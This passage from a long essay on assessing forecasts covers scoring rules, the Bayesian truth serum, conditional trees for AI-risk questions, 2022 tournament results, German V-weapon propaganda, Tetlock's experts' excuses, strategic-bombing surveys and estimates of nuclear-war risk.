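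In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They told one randomly chosen group that the most accurate forecasters would win $100. A second group could win the same prize for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew that nobody would score their forecasts. The researchers then compared all the forecasts with what happened. The table gives the median error in standard deviations from the unscored group's average, so lower is better.

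| Group | People | Error of best guesses | Error of full ranges | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored against the truth | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

People who tried to match the superforecasters made best guesses as accurate as those of people who tried to match the truth, though their full ranges were slightly worse (p = 0.03). This is good evidence that the method makes people try. But everyone could use the current oil price as a starting point, and the outcomes were known within four weeks. For a question about 2050, there is much less to look up, so two careful teams have less reason to reach the same forecast.

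A second experiment used questions nobody can settle. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted American deaths from COVID-19 and how far each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would reduce them. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.83). Later research supported their view that banning large gatherings would do little. Later studies found only weak support for the single policy they rated best, a three-week stay-at-home order, though the order they considered was stricter than most real ones.

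The forecasts of total deaths could be checked. Both teams, made up of excellent forecasters who were paid to agree, had forecast too few. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The United States recorded just under 379,000 in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

Forecasters can also agree on an answer because it is easy. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all answer zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the work, only the careful answer is stable. But this assumes that careful work leads everyone to the same number, which it plainly doesn't on questions about AI.

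Private information also causes a problem, because a forecaster scores worse by using a fact that the other team doesn't know. Karger and colleagues reply that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). However, anyone who finds it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median. An employee of an AI company who had seen secret results would do best by ignoring them. In the second experiment, 7 of the 19 forecasters who answered a follow-up survey admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

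### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed a different method in 2004, which can reward an unpopular opinion. In the Bayesian truth serum, each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score has two parts:

information score = ln(actual share who gave your answer / average predicted share)

prediction score = a penalty that grows with the gap between your predicted shares and the actual ones

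The first part of the score rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the geometric mean of people's predictions. This encourages honesty because people can reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, and so expect it to be more common than the rest of the group predicts.

As an example, an assessor asks thousands of engineers whether AI will transform the economy by 2040. Everyone starts out thinking that the share of engineers who expect this is either 60% or 20%, with equal probability. An engineer who expects it takes that as a sign that the share is high, raises the probability of 60% to three-quarters, and predicts that half of the others will say yes. An engineer who doesn't expect it lowers that probability to one-third and predicts that a third will say yes. If everyone is honest, the information scores are:

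| Actual share who expect it | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.34 | −0.34 |
| 20% | −0.59 | +0.24 |

The engineer who expects a transformation gives the first row a 75% chance, so answering "yes" earns 0.11 on average and "no" earns −0.19. For the engineer who doesn't expect one, "no" earns 0.05 on average and "yes" earns −0.28. Both do best by answering honestly, and the assessor can pay them without waiting until 2040.

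The proof assumes a large group in which everyone starts with the same beliefs, people with the same opinion draw the same conclusion from it, and the others answer honestly. AI experts start with very different beliefs. But the method may work roughly even when these assumptions fail. Karger and colleagues cite work by Frank and others (2017) in which the method made people more honest in online surveys.

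The truth serum is one of a family of methods called peer prediction. In a simple version, the assessor converts each answer into a forecast of what another, randomly chosen person will say, and gives that forecast a log score. In the example, "yes" becomes a 50% forecast that the other person will say yes, and "no" becomes a 33% forecast. An engineer who expects a transformation then averages −0.69 for "yes" and −0.75 for "no", so the honest answer again scores higher. Unlike the truth serum, this method requires the assessor to know everyone's starting beliefs. The engineers can also cheat by all agreeing to say "no", which gives each of them −0.41, a better score than either group averages by being honest.

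### Shared errors

Even if every participant is honest and diligent, these methods can only collect what the group believes. In 1937, a British official rewarded for predicting other officials' estimates of air-raid casualties would have done best to answer 50 per ton of bombs, the figure they all used. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. The right answer was 2026, but reciprocal scoring would have severely penalised anyone who gave it.

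The truth serum can help if some people know the right answer. Prelec and two colleagues suggested in 2017 that an assessor should choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people reject it. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many Americans wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that the mistake is common, so "no" turns out to be more popular than predicted. Nobody yet knows what the economy of 2040 will be like, so a surprisingly popular opinion about it may only be a new fashion.

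A high score from one of these methods is therefore evidence that a forecaster was sincere and knows the field. It can't replace checking the forecast against events, so it is worth looking for events that will happen soon and bear on the long-range question.

### Early questions that would change a long-range forecast

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find such events. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Each person named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate. The researchers turned these into 75 questions with exact conditions. A conditional tree diagrams such events, with each branch showing how the long-range probability would change.

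They measured a question's informativeness by how much the answer would be expected to change the long-range forecast. If a is the new probability and b the old one, the size of the change is:

change = a ln(a / b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a) / (1 − b))

The assessor works this out for each possible answer, averages the results, weighting each by the probability of that answer, and divides by the total uncertainty of the long-range forecast, −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b). The result is the share of the uncertainty that the question should remove.

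Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will transform the economy by 2040 and a 30% chance that it will pass a certain test of office work by 2030. If AI passes, the forecaster would raise the 20% to 40%. If it fails, the forecaster must lower it to 11.4%, because the two revised probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, have to average 20% (0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 11.4%). The change, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0.105 nats after a pass and 0.026 after a failure, for a weighted average of 0.050. The initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0.500 nats, so learning the test result should remove about 10% of it on average.

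| Early event | Chance of the event | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the office test | 30% | 40% | 11.4% | 10% |
| Something astonishing | 1% | 95% | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| Something nearly certain | 90% | 21% | 11% | 0.6% |

The astonishing event would nearly settle the question, but it is so unlikely that the forecaster learns little, on average, from asking about it. The interviewers found that people tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events rather than duller, more likely ones.

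Eight superforecasters rated 13 of the questions in detail and later rated others, including popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The most informative question due by 2030 was whether AI systems would shut many people out of things like bank accounts, elections or the internet. It removed 3.55% of the uncertainty about extinction. The best popular question, whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence, removed 0.28%.

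Eight people is a very small sample, and one strong opinion could push a question to the top. The same eight also helped select the interview questions for the detailed survey, whereas the popular questions came from sites that don't try to find informative ones. More importantly, the measure relies on people's predictions of how they would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether they changed their minds as predicted.

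Even the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response, removed only 6.34% of the uncertainty. These questions concerned extinction, and a forecast about the economy might have better early signs. But an assessor will probably need several questions that don't all depend on the same event.

Some questions also inform one group more than another. The superforecasters, who gave extinction an average probability of 0.25%, learned most from questions about actual harm. The experts surveyed, whose average was 16.8%, learned more from questions about what AI can do and whether developers can control it. McCaslin and colleagues therefore also calculate how much an answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. An assessor trying to settle a dispute should prefer questions that score well on this measure, because an answer that changes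 only one side's mind may leave the two as far apart as before.

### The 2022 tournament's first results

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters underestimated AI even more than experts did, combined short-range and long-range questions. Its 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and some were about human extinction by 2100. The organisers hoped to learn whether people who were accurate in the short run had different views of the long run.

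The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes large errors in two directions on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025, so their log scores on the question are −3.8 and −2.5 respectively. Participants expected too much of climate technology. Experts predicted that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. A general belief that technology moves slowly, or that it moves quickly, can't explain both errors.

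The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. This supports using a crowd's forecast as a stand-in for the outcome, although both groups had underestimated AI, so their median did too. Individuals also failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Such questions are a poor test of whether someone can foresee a sudden change.

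The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of long-range risk. An assessor who listened only to the most accurate participants would have heard much the same range of views about 2100 as the whole group held. The finding rests on only 38 results, many of them unsurprising, so it doesn't prove that short-range skill is irrelevant to long-range forecasts.

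The next large group of questions falls due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the superforecasters' log score will be −4.6 and the experts' −2.4, so the experts will have done much better. If he hasn't, the scores will be −0.01 and −0.09, and the superforecasters will be only slightly ahead.

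## Judging a forecast when the date slips or the test goes badly

Forecasters take a bad score seriously only if they accept that the question has been settled, and many do not. When the date passes, they set a new one and give a reason for the delay. Sometimes the reason is good, as when the V-2's engineers discovered late that their missiles were breaking up in the air. An assessor has to tell an honest revision from an excuse, although both come with a later date and an explanation.

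### Germany waits for its revenge weapons

In 1942 German leaders were already promising to retaliate for British bombing, but they meant ordinary air raids. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, and Hermann Göring, who led the air force, both said that Germany would have to defeat the Soviet Union first. In the spring of 1943, after the defeat at Stalingrad and with British raids getting heavier, Goebbels began to promise, in vague terms, a terrible and decisive retaliation (*Vergeltung*). He quietly dropped the condition about the Soviet Union, which no longer looked likely to be met.

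The SD, the intelligence service of the SS, secretly reported on how Germans received these promises. Kirwin used the reports in the thesis *Nazi domestic propaganda and popular response, 1943-45* and found that doubts first appeared at the end of May 1943, though most people still expected the promised blow by early autumn. Many reasoned that the leaders would not destroy their credibility with a false promise, so they took the repetition of the forecast as evidence that it was true.

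On 1 July the Nazi Party told its speakers to explain the wait by saying that Germany could carry out a small retaliation at once, but that a truly fantastic one required patience. Every month of delay could then count as a sign of a bigger weapon. A few days later the government barred newspapers from discussing retaliation unless a minister had raised it in a speech, and in September the Party instructed speakers not to name a date. Hitler's speeches that September and November restored people's confidence only briefly.

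Meanwhile, expectations rose. The SD reported in October that Germans had at first thought retaliation would be important but not decisive. Most now expected it to knock Britain out of the war within days or weeks, after which the United States would lose interest and the Soviet Union would collapse. No test result justified the larger claim, but people needed more from the weapons because Germany's position had worsened.

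The propagandist Schwarz van Berk made the boldest promise on 5 December, when he wrote that the date of the attack no longer depended on finishing the weapons, only on choosing the right psychological moment. The factory had not yet assembled its first V-2. He added that it would be useless merely to repay "ruins with ruins". Many readers expected the attack by Christmas, and when it did not come, the SD found that those who had just believed most strongly were now deeply pessimistic. On 6 June 1944, the day the Allies landed in Normandy, its Frankfurt office reported a crisis of confidence among much of the population.

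A week later the first V-1 flying bombs hit London, and people who had mocked the idea of retaliation began to talk as if the war were over. According to the German Propaganda Archive, Goebbels wrote in his diary on 18 June that some were already betting on an early end to the war. He had ordered the press to be cautious, but a rival official, Otto Dietrich, had told newspapers to announce that the great day had come.

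Disappointment set in within two or three days. German newspapers and radio quoted British politicians and newspapers, so people could tell that Parliament was still sitting and the British press was still publishing. By the end of July people in Schwerin were pointing out that Hamburg had been destroyed in a few days, while London was carrying on after five weeks. People in bombed cities also judged the V-1 by whether the raids on them stopped. The raids continued, and the V-1 acquired the nickname *Versager Nr. 1*, or "Failure No. 1".

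The propagandists then claimed instead that the V-1 was a military weapon that tied down British forces and disrupted the invasion, and they ridiculed anyone who had expected a few dozen of them to destroy England. The new claim was easier to check, because German soldiers in France could tell their families what was happening there. As the Allies advanced, people concluded that the weapon had no strategic effect either. Some also remembered the promise of the previous winter and observed that the V-1 had only caused destruction in England in return for the destruction in Germany.

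Many people moved their hopes to the V-2. In July Goebbels claimed to have seen new weapons that made his heart stand still. But when V-2s began falling on London in September, the regime kept the news from Germans for two months. When they finally heard it, they sensibly concluded that if nobody had noticed the weapon in all that time, it could not be having much effect. They were less disappointed than in the summer, mainly because they had expected less. Within days, though, there were rumours about a V-3.

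SD reports were not opinion polls, and they may understate doubt because the regime executed people for defeatist remarks. Kirwin also warns that they can't fully separate belief in the weapons from people's general mood about the war. But offices in different parts of Germany described the same pattern, with belief rising after a promise and falling soon afterwards when nothing happened. Ordinary Germans noticed each failure fairly quickly, but many believed the next promise too, because otherwise they would have had to accept that Germany was losing.

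### The claim that the weapons came too late

In July 1943 the SD office in Schwerin reported a growing belief that retaliation would be pointless unless it began by August or September, because by then bombing would have crippled German industry. This was a proper forecast because it set a deadline. After the war, people could keep their faith in the weapons by saying they had come too late. German ex-generals wrote memoirs blaming Hitler for the delays, and Neufeld says these memoirs strengthened a feeling in the West that the Allies had narrowly escaped.

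Nobody can rerun the war with earlier V-2s, but we can check the claim's assumptions, which are that the weapons could have been ready sooner and would then have worked. Neufeld, who argues that they came too early, shows how immature several of them were even in 1944. The Me 262 jet fighter's engines needed an overhaul every few flying hours. The Me 163 rocket fighter used up its fuel in five minutes and then had to glide home, when American pilots could easily shoot it down. The V-1 and V-2 could be aimed only at something as large as a city. By the end of 1941, Germany was already fighting the British Commonwealth, the Soviet Union and the United States, and no plausible number of missiles would have offset their combined strength.

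General Dwight Eisenhower, who commanded the Normandy landings, made a narrower claim in his memoirs. He thought the invasion might have been extremely difficult or even impossible if the Germans had used the new weapons six months earlier. This is more plausible, because disrupting crowded ports for a few weeks is much easier than winning a war. But by Kirwin's figures, only about 2,400 of the 8,000 V-1s launched in the main attack reached London, and a port is a much smaller target.

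### How Tetlock's experts explained their errors

People who have no propaganda ministry to support them also explain away failed forecasts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over nearly two decades. He also interviewed some of them after the results were known. In one set of these interviews, experts who had been 80% confident had been right only about half the time.

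Tetlock measured how far such a result should change an expert's mind. Before the event, he asked experts how likely various outcomes were if their own view of a country was right, and how likely they were if a rival view was right. He then used Bayes' rule to calculate from their answers how much they should revise their views. According to CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book, experts generally gave probabilities as though they were certainly right and their rivals were wrong.

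Suppose an expert is 80% sure of their view, and says that a coup has an 80% chance if they are right and a 20% chance if their rivals are. If no coup happens, the expert's confidence should fall to 50%, because the chance that the expert was right and there would be no coup (0.8 × 0.2) equals the chance that the rivals were right and there would be no coup (0.2 × 0.8). Tetlock found that when events went against them, "foxes", who draw on many ideas, made 59% of the revision that Bayes' rule required, while "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, made only 19%. In this example, the fox would end up 62% confident and the hedgehog 74%.

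Experts who had been wrong explained why their view had survived. Tetlock lists seven such defences, and most of them are sometimes correct:

| Defence | When it is a fair reply |
|---|---|
| The conditions for the forecast were not met | The forecaster named the conditions beforehand, and others can check them |
| An outside shock interfered | The forecaster had excluded shocks of that kind in advance |
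| It nearly happened | Evidence other than the forecaster's opinion shows that it was close |
| Only the timing was off | The forecaster gave a range of dates that has not yet run out |
| Politics can't be predicted | The forecaster's original probabilities were cautious |
| It was the right mistake to make | The opposite mistake would have been worse (this defends a decision, not a forecast) |
| Something unlikely happened | The forecaster has a long record in which unlikely events happen about as often as stated |

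Some experts who had expected Canada to break up could argue that they were nearly right, because the separatists lost Quebec's 1995 independence referendum by only 49.4% to 50.6%. Experts who had expected hardliners to keep control of the Soviet Union had a weaker case when they cited the failed coup of August 1991, because it collapsed in three days and nobody can measure how close it came to succeeding.

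These defences are suspect mainly because forecasters use them when they were wrong, but rarely say after a success that they were nearly wrong or lucky with the timing. An assessor can therefore ask forecasters to apply the same defence to their successes. A forecaster who gets half credit for a near miss should also get only half credit for a narrow success.

If a forecast was vague enough, the forecaster may not need a defence. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that neither American liberals nor conservatives foresaw how radical Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet reforms would be. Liberals had feared that President Reagan's hostility would make the Soviet leaders more repressive, and conservatives had thought the system could not change. Afterwards nearly everyone felt they had been right in some way. Conservatives, for instance, decided that American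 pressure had forced the change.

### What happened to the flying-saucer cult

A famous study appears to show that failure strengthens believers' faith. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue believers first. Neither came. Early that morning, Martin said she had received a new message that God had cancelled the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, the committed members kept their faith and began trying to convert others, although they had previously avoided publicity. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel, and try to reduce, when their beliefs conflict with each other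 or with the facts.

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with the researchers' recently unsealed notes from Festinger's archive and with magazines of the time. The comparison undermines the book's account in three ways.

First, the group had been seeking converts for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and leading member, published the prophecy in a magazine in September 1954, although the book says nobody printed it. According to the notes, members also worked hard to persuade five visiting teenagers that they were among the 144,000 people to be saved.

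Second, the researchers influenced what they were supposed to observe. Members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority called Brother Henry. After the saucers failed to appear, he told Laughead that his own faith was weakening and asked for help. Laughead responded with the speech about refusing to doubt that became important evidence for the theory. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin cheered up at once and began writing the message that explained the failure.

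Third, the belief did not last. The group soon broke up, and none of the 24 volumes of teachings that Martin's later followers compiled defends the prophecy or the message that replaced it.

Studies of other groups give the original claim little support. Researchers who followed a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i group after failed predictions of catastrophe did not find the surge of recruitment that Festinger's theory predicted, and the Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm. Kelly also argues that reviews of failed prophecy suffer from survivorship bias, because surviving cults are easier to study than collapsed ones. The same bias affects how people judge technology, because they remember that neural networks succeeded after decades of disappointment but mostly forget the research programmes that never recovered.

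The psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones and a co-author defend the wider theory in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026). They point out that thousands of later experiments support it, and that Festinger never claimed belief always grows after a failed prediction or lasts forever. He set five conditions for it to grow, including that believers have taken actions that are hard to undo and have other believers around them. In one experiment the paper cites, Christians who accepted a fake article denying that Jesus was the son of God afterwards reported stronger belief in his divinity. So the theory may be sound even if its most famous example is not.

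Kelly's evidence also includes a subtler kind of evasion, in which believers change what a prophecy meant so that it has not quite failed. In 1955 Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps "our spirits" had been lifted. Kelly treats these remarks as signs that the two had abandoned the prophecy, but they were also reinterpreting it. An assessor is more likely to meet this response than a burst of fervour, which is a good reason to write down exactly what a forecast means before its date arrives.

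### Who gains from a forecast

Trenchard's claims for the bomber grew while he was defending the RAF's independence, and candidates for its staff college had to give the approved answer about air power in their examination. Robertson argues that this examination produced staff officers who were unprepared to question the central ideas of their profession. An organisation can lose its internal critics this way without anyone deciding to silence them. The belief that strategic bombing would be decisive became, in Robertson's words, "an article of faith".

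Most of these officers were probably sincere. Biddle uses cognitive psychology to explain how people tend to see what suits their interests, often without realising it. British and American airmen largely dismissed the bombing in the Spanish Civil War as irrelevant because the war was not between major powers. Yet the RAF had been willing to learn from bombing tribesmen, who were even less like a major power but whose defeat supported its theory.

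The same thing happened after the Butt Report used photographs to show in 1941 that most British bombers were missing their targets by miles. Richard Peirse, the head of Bomber Command, objected that such poor accuracy could not have produced the damage "which is known to have been achieved". But that damage was known mainly from the crews' own reports, which the photographs had just shown to be unreliable. The next month Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, was defending a plan for 4,000 heavy bombers to break German morale. This was partly reasonable, since a crew that can't find a factory may still find a city. But the RAF was also responding to a failed test by asking for more and making a claim that would be harder to check. Churchill replied that the Air Staff's pre-war predictions of destruction had greatly misled the government, and warned Portal against placing "unbounded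 confidence" in bombing.

Sociologists of expectations study how promises about technology attract money and allies. In *Promising Technology* (1993), Harro van Lente described how a promise can become a requirement. Engineers announce what a technology could do, funders put it on their agenda, and the engineers then have to deliver it. Rivals join in for fear of being left behind. The standard example is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip companies came to plan their research around it, which helped make it true.

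A promise that attracts funding can make the early steps in a forecast more likely, which are that the technology works and that companies produce it. It does much less for the later steps, because paying for data centres doesn't ensure that customers will find a profitable use for them or that a rival state will fail to respond.

AI companies have the most obvious motive, because they need investors to believe that very large effects are coming soon. They also benefit when governments believe their products are safe. Critics have motives too. Predicting a collapse brings readers and speaking invitations, and a researcher with a rival approach to AI may win funding if the current one disappoints. Some critics depend on the companies' claims. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology and then warns of the consequences.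 Safety advocates raise money more easily when the danger looks large and near. They may also believe that exaggerating a danger is a better mistake than missing one. This is Tetlock's sixth defence, and it can be a sensible basis for policy, but it still biases their probability estimates.

These motives should affect how much weight an assessor gives to a person's word, not to their evidence. A company's announcement that its model is revolutionary is not evidence if the company would have made it whether or not it was true, but a test result that the company did not control can still be strong evidence.

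It also helps to see what people are prepared to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. In December 2024 the AI critic Gary Marcus made a public bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, on whether AI could do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if it could, and Brundage would give $20,000 if it couldn't. Companies that spend their own money on data centres also take a risk. Taking such risks shows that people believe what they say, but they can still be wrong.

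### Two surveys of the same bombing

People may disagree about the result even after the decisive test. The bombing of Germany was the test that the forecasters of the 1920s had been waiting for, and the United States and Britain both set up official surveys to find out what it had achieved.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey was by far the larger, with room for more than a thousand staff. It reported that its investigators often worked close behind the front to save German records, and that four of them were killed. Its summary report of September 1945 called Allied air power "decisive in the war in Western Europe". But German arms production had roughly tripled between early 1942 and the summer of 1944, despite the bombing. The survey gave most of the credit to the later attacks on oil and transport. It found that bombing had badly lowered German morale, but that people had kept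 working efficiently as long as they had the means.

The survey's verdict of "decisive" therefore does not confirm the pre-war forecast. Trenchard and others had expected bombing to win quickly, mainly by breaking the enemy's will. According to the survey, it helped to win after years of effort, by wrecking the German economy while Allied armies closed in from both sides.

The small British Bombing Survey Unit was even less impressed by attacks on cities. Its main report, largely the work of the scientist Solly Zuckerman, concluded that these attacks had done little to reduce war production, and that attacks on railways and canals had been the main cause of Germany's economic collapse. Zuckerman was judging his own proposal, since he had planned the railway bombing in 1944 and fought for it against American commanders who preferred oil targets. The report was circulated to very few people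 and was not published until 1998.

Critics and defenders of the bombing have each used the figures that suit them. Critics cite the tripling of German arms production. Defenders reply that nearly three-quarters of the bombs fell on Germany after June 1944, and that production would have risen even faster without the earlier raids. The economic historian Adam Tooze supported this last point in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), arguing that the 1943 raids on the Ruhr stopped the growth of German arms output for months. Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command from 1942, made the British equivalent of the claim that the V-2 came too late when he argued in his memoirs that bombing alone could have defeated Germany if he had received a large enough force sooner.

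The American survey's report on Japan caused a similar argument. It concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or a planned invasion. Supporters of air power used this as evidence for conventional bombing, and opponents of the atomic bombings used it to argue that the bombs had been unnecessary. The historian Barton Bernstein later argued that the survey's own interviews with Japanese leaders did not justify such confidence. Gian Gentile showed in *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?* (2001) that the US Air Force and Navy both drew on the survey in their late-1940s disputes over money and control of the atomic mission.

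The surveys had excellent access to records and witnesses, but they couldn't observe how the war would have gone without the bombing, and the forecast was too imprecise to test without that comparison. If the Air Staff had written in 1938 that a year of bombing would reduce German arms output by a third, the surveys could have settled the question from production figures. Its forecast was about victory, so judging it depends on how the war would otherwise have gone, and historians still disagree about that.

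### Checking a revised forecast

When a forecaster announces a new date, an assessor should first check what lag the old forecast allowed for. If it gave a range of dates that has not yet passed, a delay may be unremarkable. If it gave no lag, the forecaster can call any delay normal.

The next check is whether the revisions go both ways. Forecasters who use evidence well should not expect their forecast to move up or down on average, because if they did, they should move it now. The check works best on the probability of a fixed claim, such as "before 2035", because a median date can move later every year without any bias. If someone thinks an event that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening each year, with a median wait of ten years, their median will still be ten years away after each quiet year. Even the probability of a fixed claim may fall a little in every quiet year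 and then jump when a breakthrough comes, so a run of small downward revisions isn't proof of bias. A forecast that always changes after good news and never after bad news is more suspicious.

According to the formula for a missing effect, a missed date should also lower the probability that the event will ever happen. A forecaster who was 80% sure before the date passed and is still 80% sure after moving it has ignored the failure.

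Finally, the revised forecast needs a new failure condition, stating what observation would count against it and by what date. The German Party speakers who told people to wait for something truly fantastic gave none.

The table applies these checks to the AI Futures Project, which predicts rapid change, and to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts slow change.

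| Check | AI Futures Project | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Was the lag fixed in advance? | Yes, month by month, although the authors' own medians were later than the story | Only as "decades" |
| Do revisions go both ways? | Yes, later in 2025 and earlier in 2026 | There is no numerical forecast to revise |
| Does a missed date cost anything? | Partly | There is no date to miss |
| Is there a new failure condition? | Yes, a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | None with a date |

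The AI Futures Project does well on most of these checks, but its method of dividing the remaining time by the measured pace can change only the predicted date of the takeoff, not the probability that it ever happens. The group could fix this by publishing, with every update, the probability of no takeoff before some fixed year, such as 2040. Its latest forecast also assumes that companies and governments do not deliberately slow down. That condition is fair because the group stated it in advance, but the group should also define what would count as a slowdown. Otherwise it could blame a miss on almost any new law or delayed product in 2027.

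Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer anyone who cites rapid progress on test scores by distinguishing methods from adoption, because they did not invent that distinction after the scores went up. But a forecast of slow change seems right in every quiet year, so it needs a result that could show early on that it is wrong.

One possible measure is the share of working hours in which people use AI, which was at most 3.5% in the 2024 survey the forecasters cite. They might say, for instance, that a share above one-third by 2030 would count heavily against their forecast. They would also have to say now whether using AI for a third of the working day counts as adoption, or whether firms must have reorganised around it. If they decided that only after the number came in, they could reinterpret the forecast to fit the result, as Laughead did when he explained that only spirits had been lifted.

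## Weighing forecasts whose decisive test may never be run

An assessor needs a result to check a revised forecast against, and some forecasts may never have one. People may act on a forecast and so prevent the event that would have tested it, as governments have done with nuclear deterrence. The test can also be a disaster that leaves nobody to record that the forecast came true, as it would be if advanced AI killed everyone.

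### Seventy-one years of nuclear deterrence

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Supporters of deterrence credit the weapons themselves, because an attacker would have faced destruction in return. Their explanation is a forecast about what enemies would do if that threat disappeared. The nuclear powers believed it and kept their weapons, so nobody has seen what would have happened without them.

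Ward Wilson, a critic of nuclear weapons, explained on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2013) why it is hard to tell whether nuclear deterrence works. Deterrence happens inside a leader's head, where nobody can measure it, and a leader who backed down out of fear has good reason to deny it later. There would also have been peace if the other side had never meant to attack. Wilson points out that no storm the size of Hurricane Sandy had struck for a century before it, but this did not prove that one never could.

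The years without nuclear war limit how high the yearly risk can have been. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman counts from 1955, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, and treats each year as the toss of a coin that might land on nuclear war. By late 2026, 71 years have passed without one. If the risk is p every year, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)⁷¹. This chance falls to 5% when p is 4.1%, so 4.1% is a conventional upper bound on the yearly risk.

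| Yearly risk | Chance of 71 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in an 85-year lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06% | Over 99.9% |
| 4.1% | 5% | 97% |
| 1% | 49% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 million | Nearly 100% | About 1 in a million |

The 71 years without a nuclear war are strong evidence against a risk of 10% a year but hardly help us choose among lower figures. Such a run is only about twice as likely if the annual risk is one in 100 million as it is if the risk is 1%. Hellman considers a risk of one in 100 million acceptable, whereas at 1% a child born today would have a better than even chance of seeing a nuclear war in their lifetime.

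### What near misses add

Engineers estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened by studying how often their early steps occur. Hellman's example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal crash before July 2000 and so looked like the safest airliner. But its tyres failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower jets, and more than a tenth of those failures punctured a fuel tank. The crash that July began the same way as those earlier failures, when a tyre burst and a piece of it ruptured a tank. The fuel then caught fire and the aircraft came down.

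Modellers treat nuclear crises the same way. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If such a war had a 50% chance of becoming nuclear, the crisis carried a 17–25% chance of nuclear war. Averaged over the 71 years, that is 0.2–0.4% a year, without counting any other crisis or false alarm.

Hellman puts the total risk of nuclear war at around 1% a year, though only as an order of magnitude. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, considered three routes to nuclear war (a crisis, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war that escalates) and found that its expected probability over 66 years had been above 50%, which would require a constant risk of more than 1% a year. The agreement between the two is weak evidence, because any such estimate needs a good deal of guesswork. For instance, Hellman suggests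 a 25% chance that a Soviet submarine would have fired its nuclear torpedo in 1962, because one of the two officers reportedly involved wanted to. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes how several current conflicts could turn nuclear, but does not try to estimate the size of the risk.

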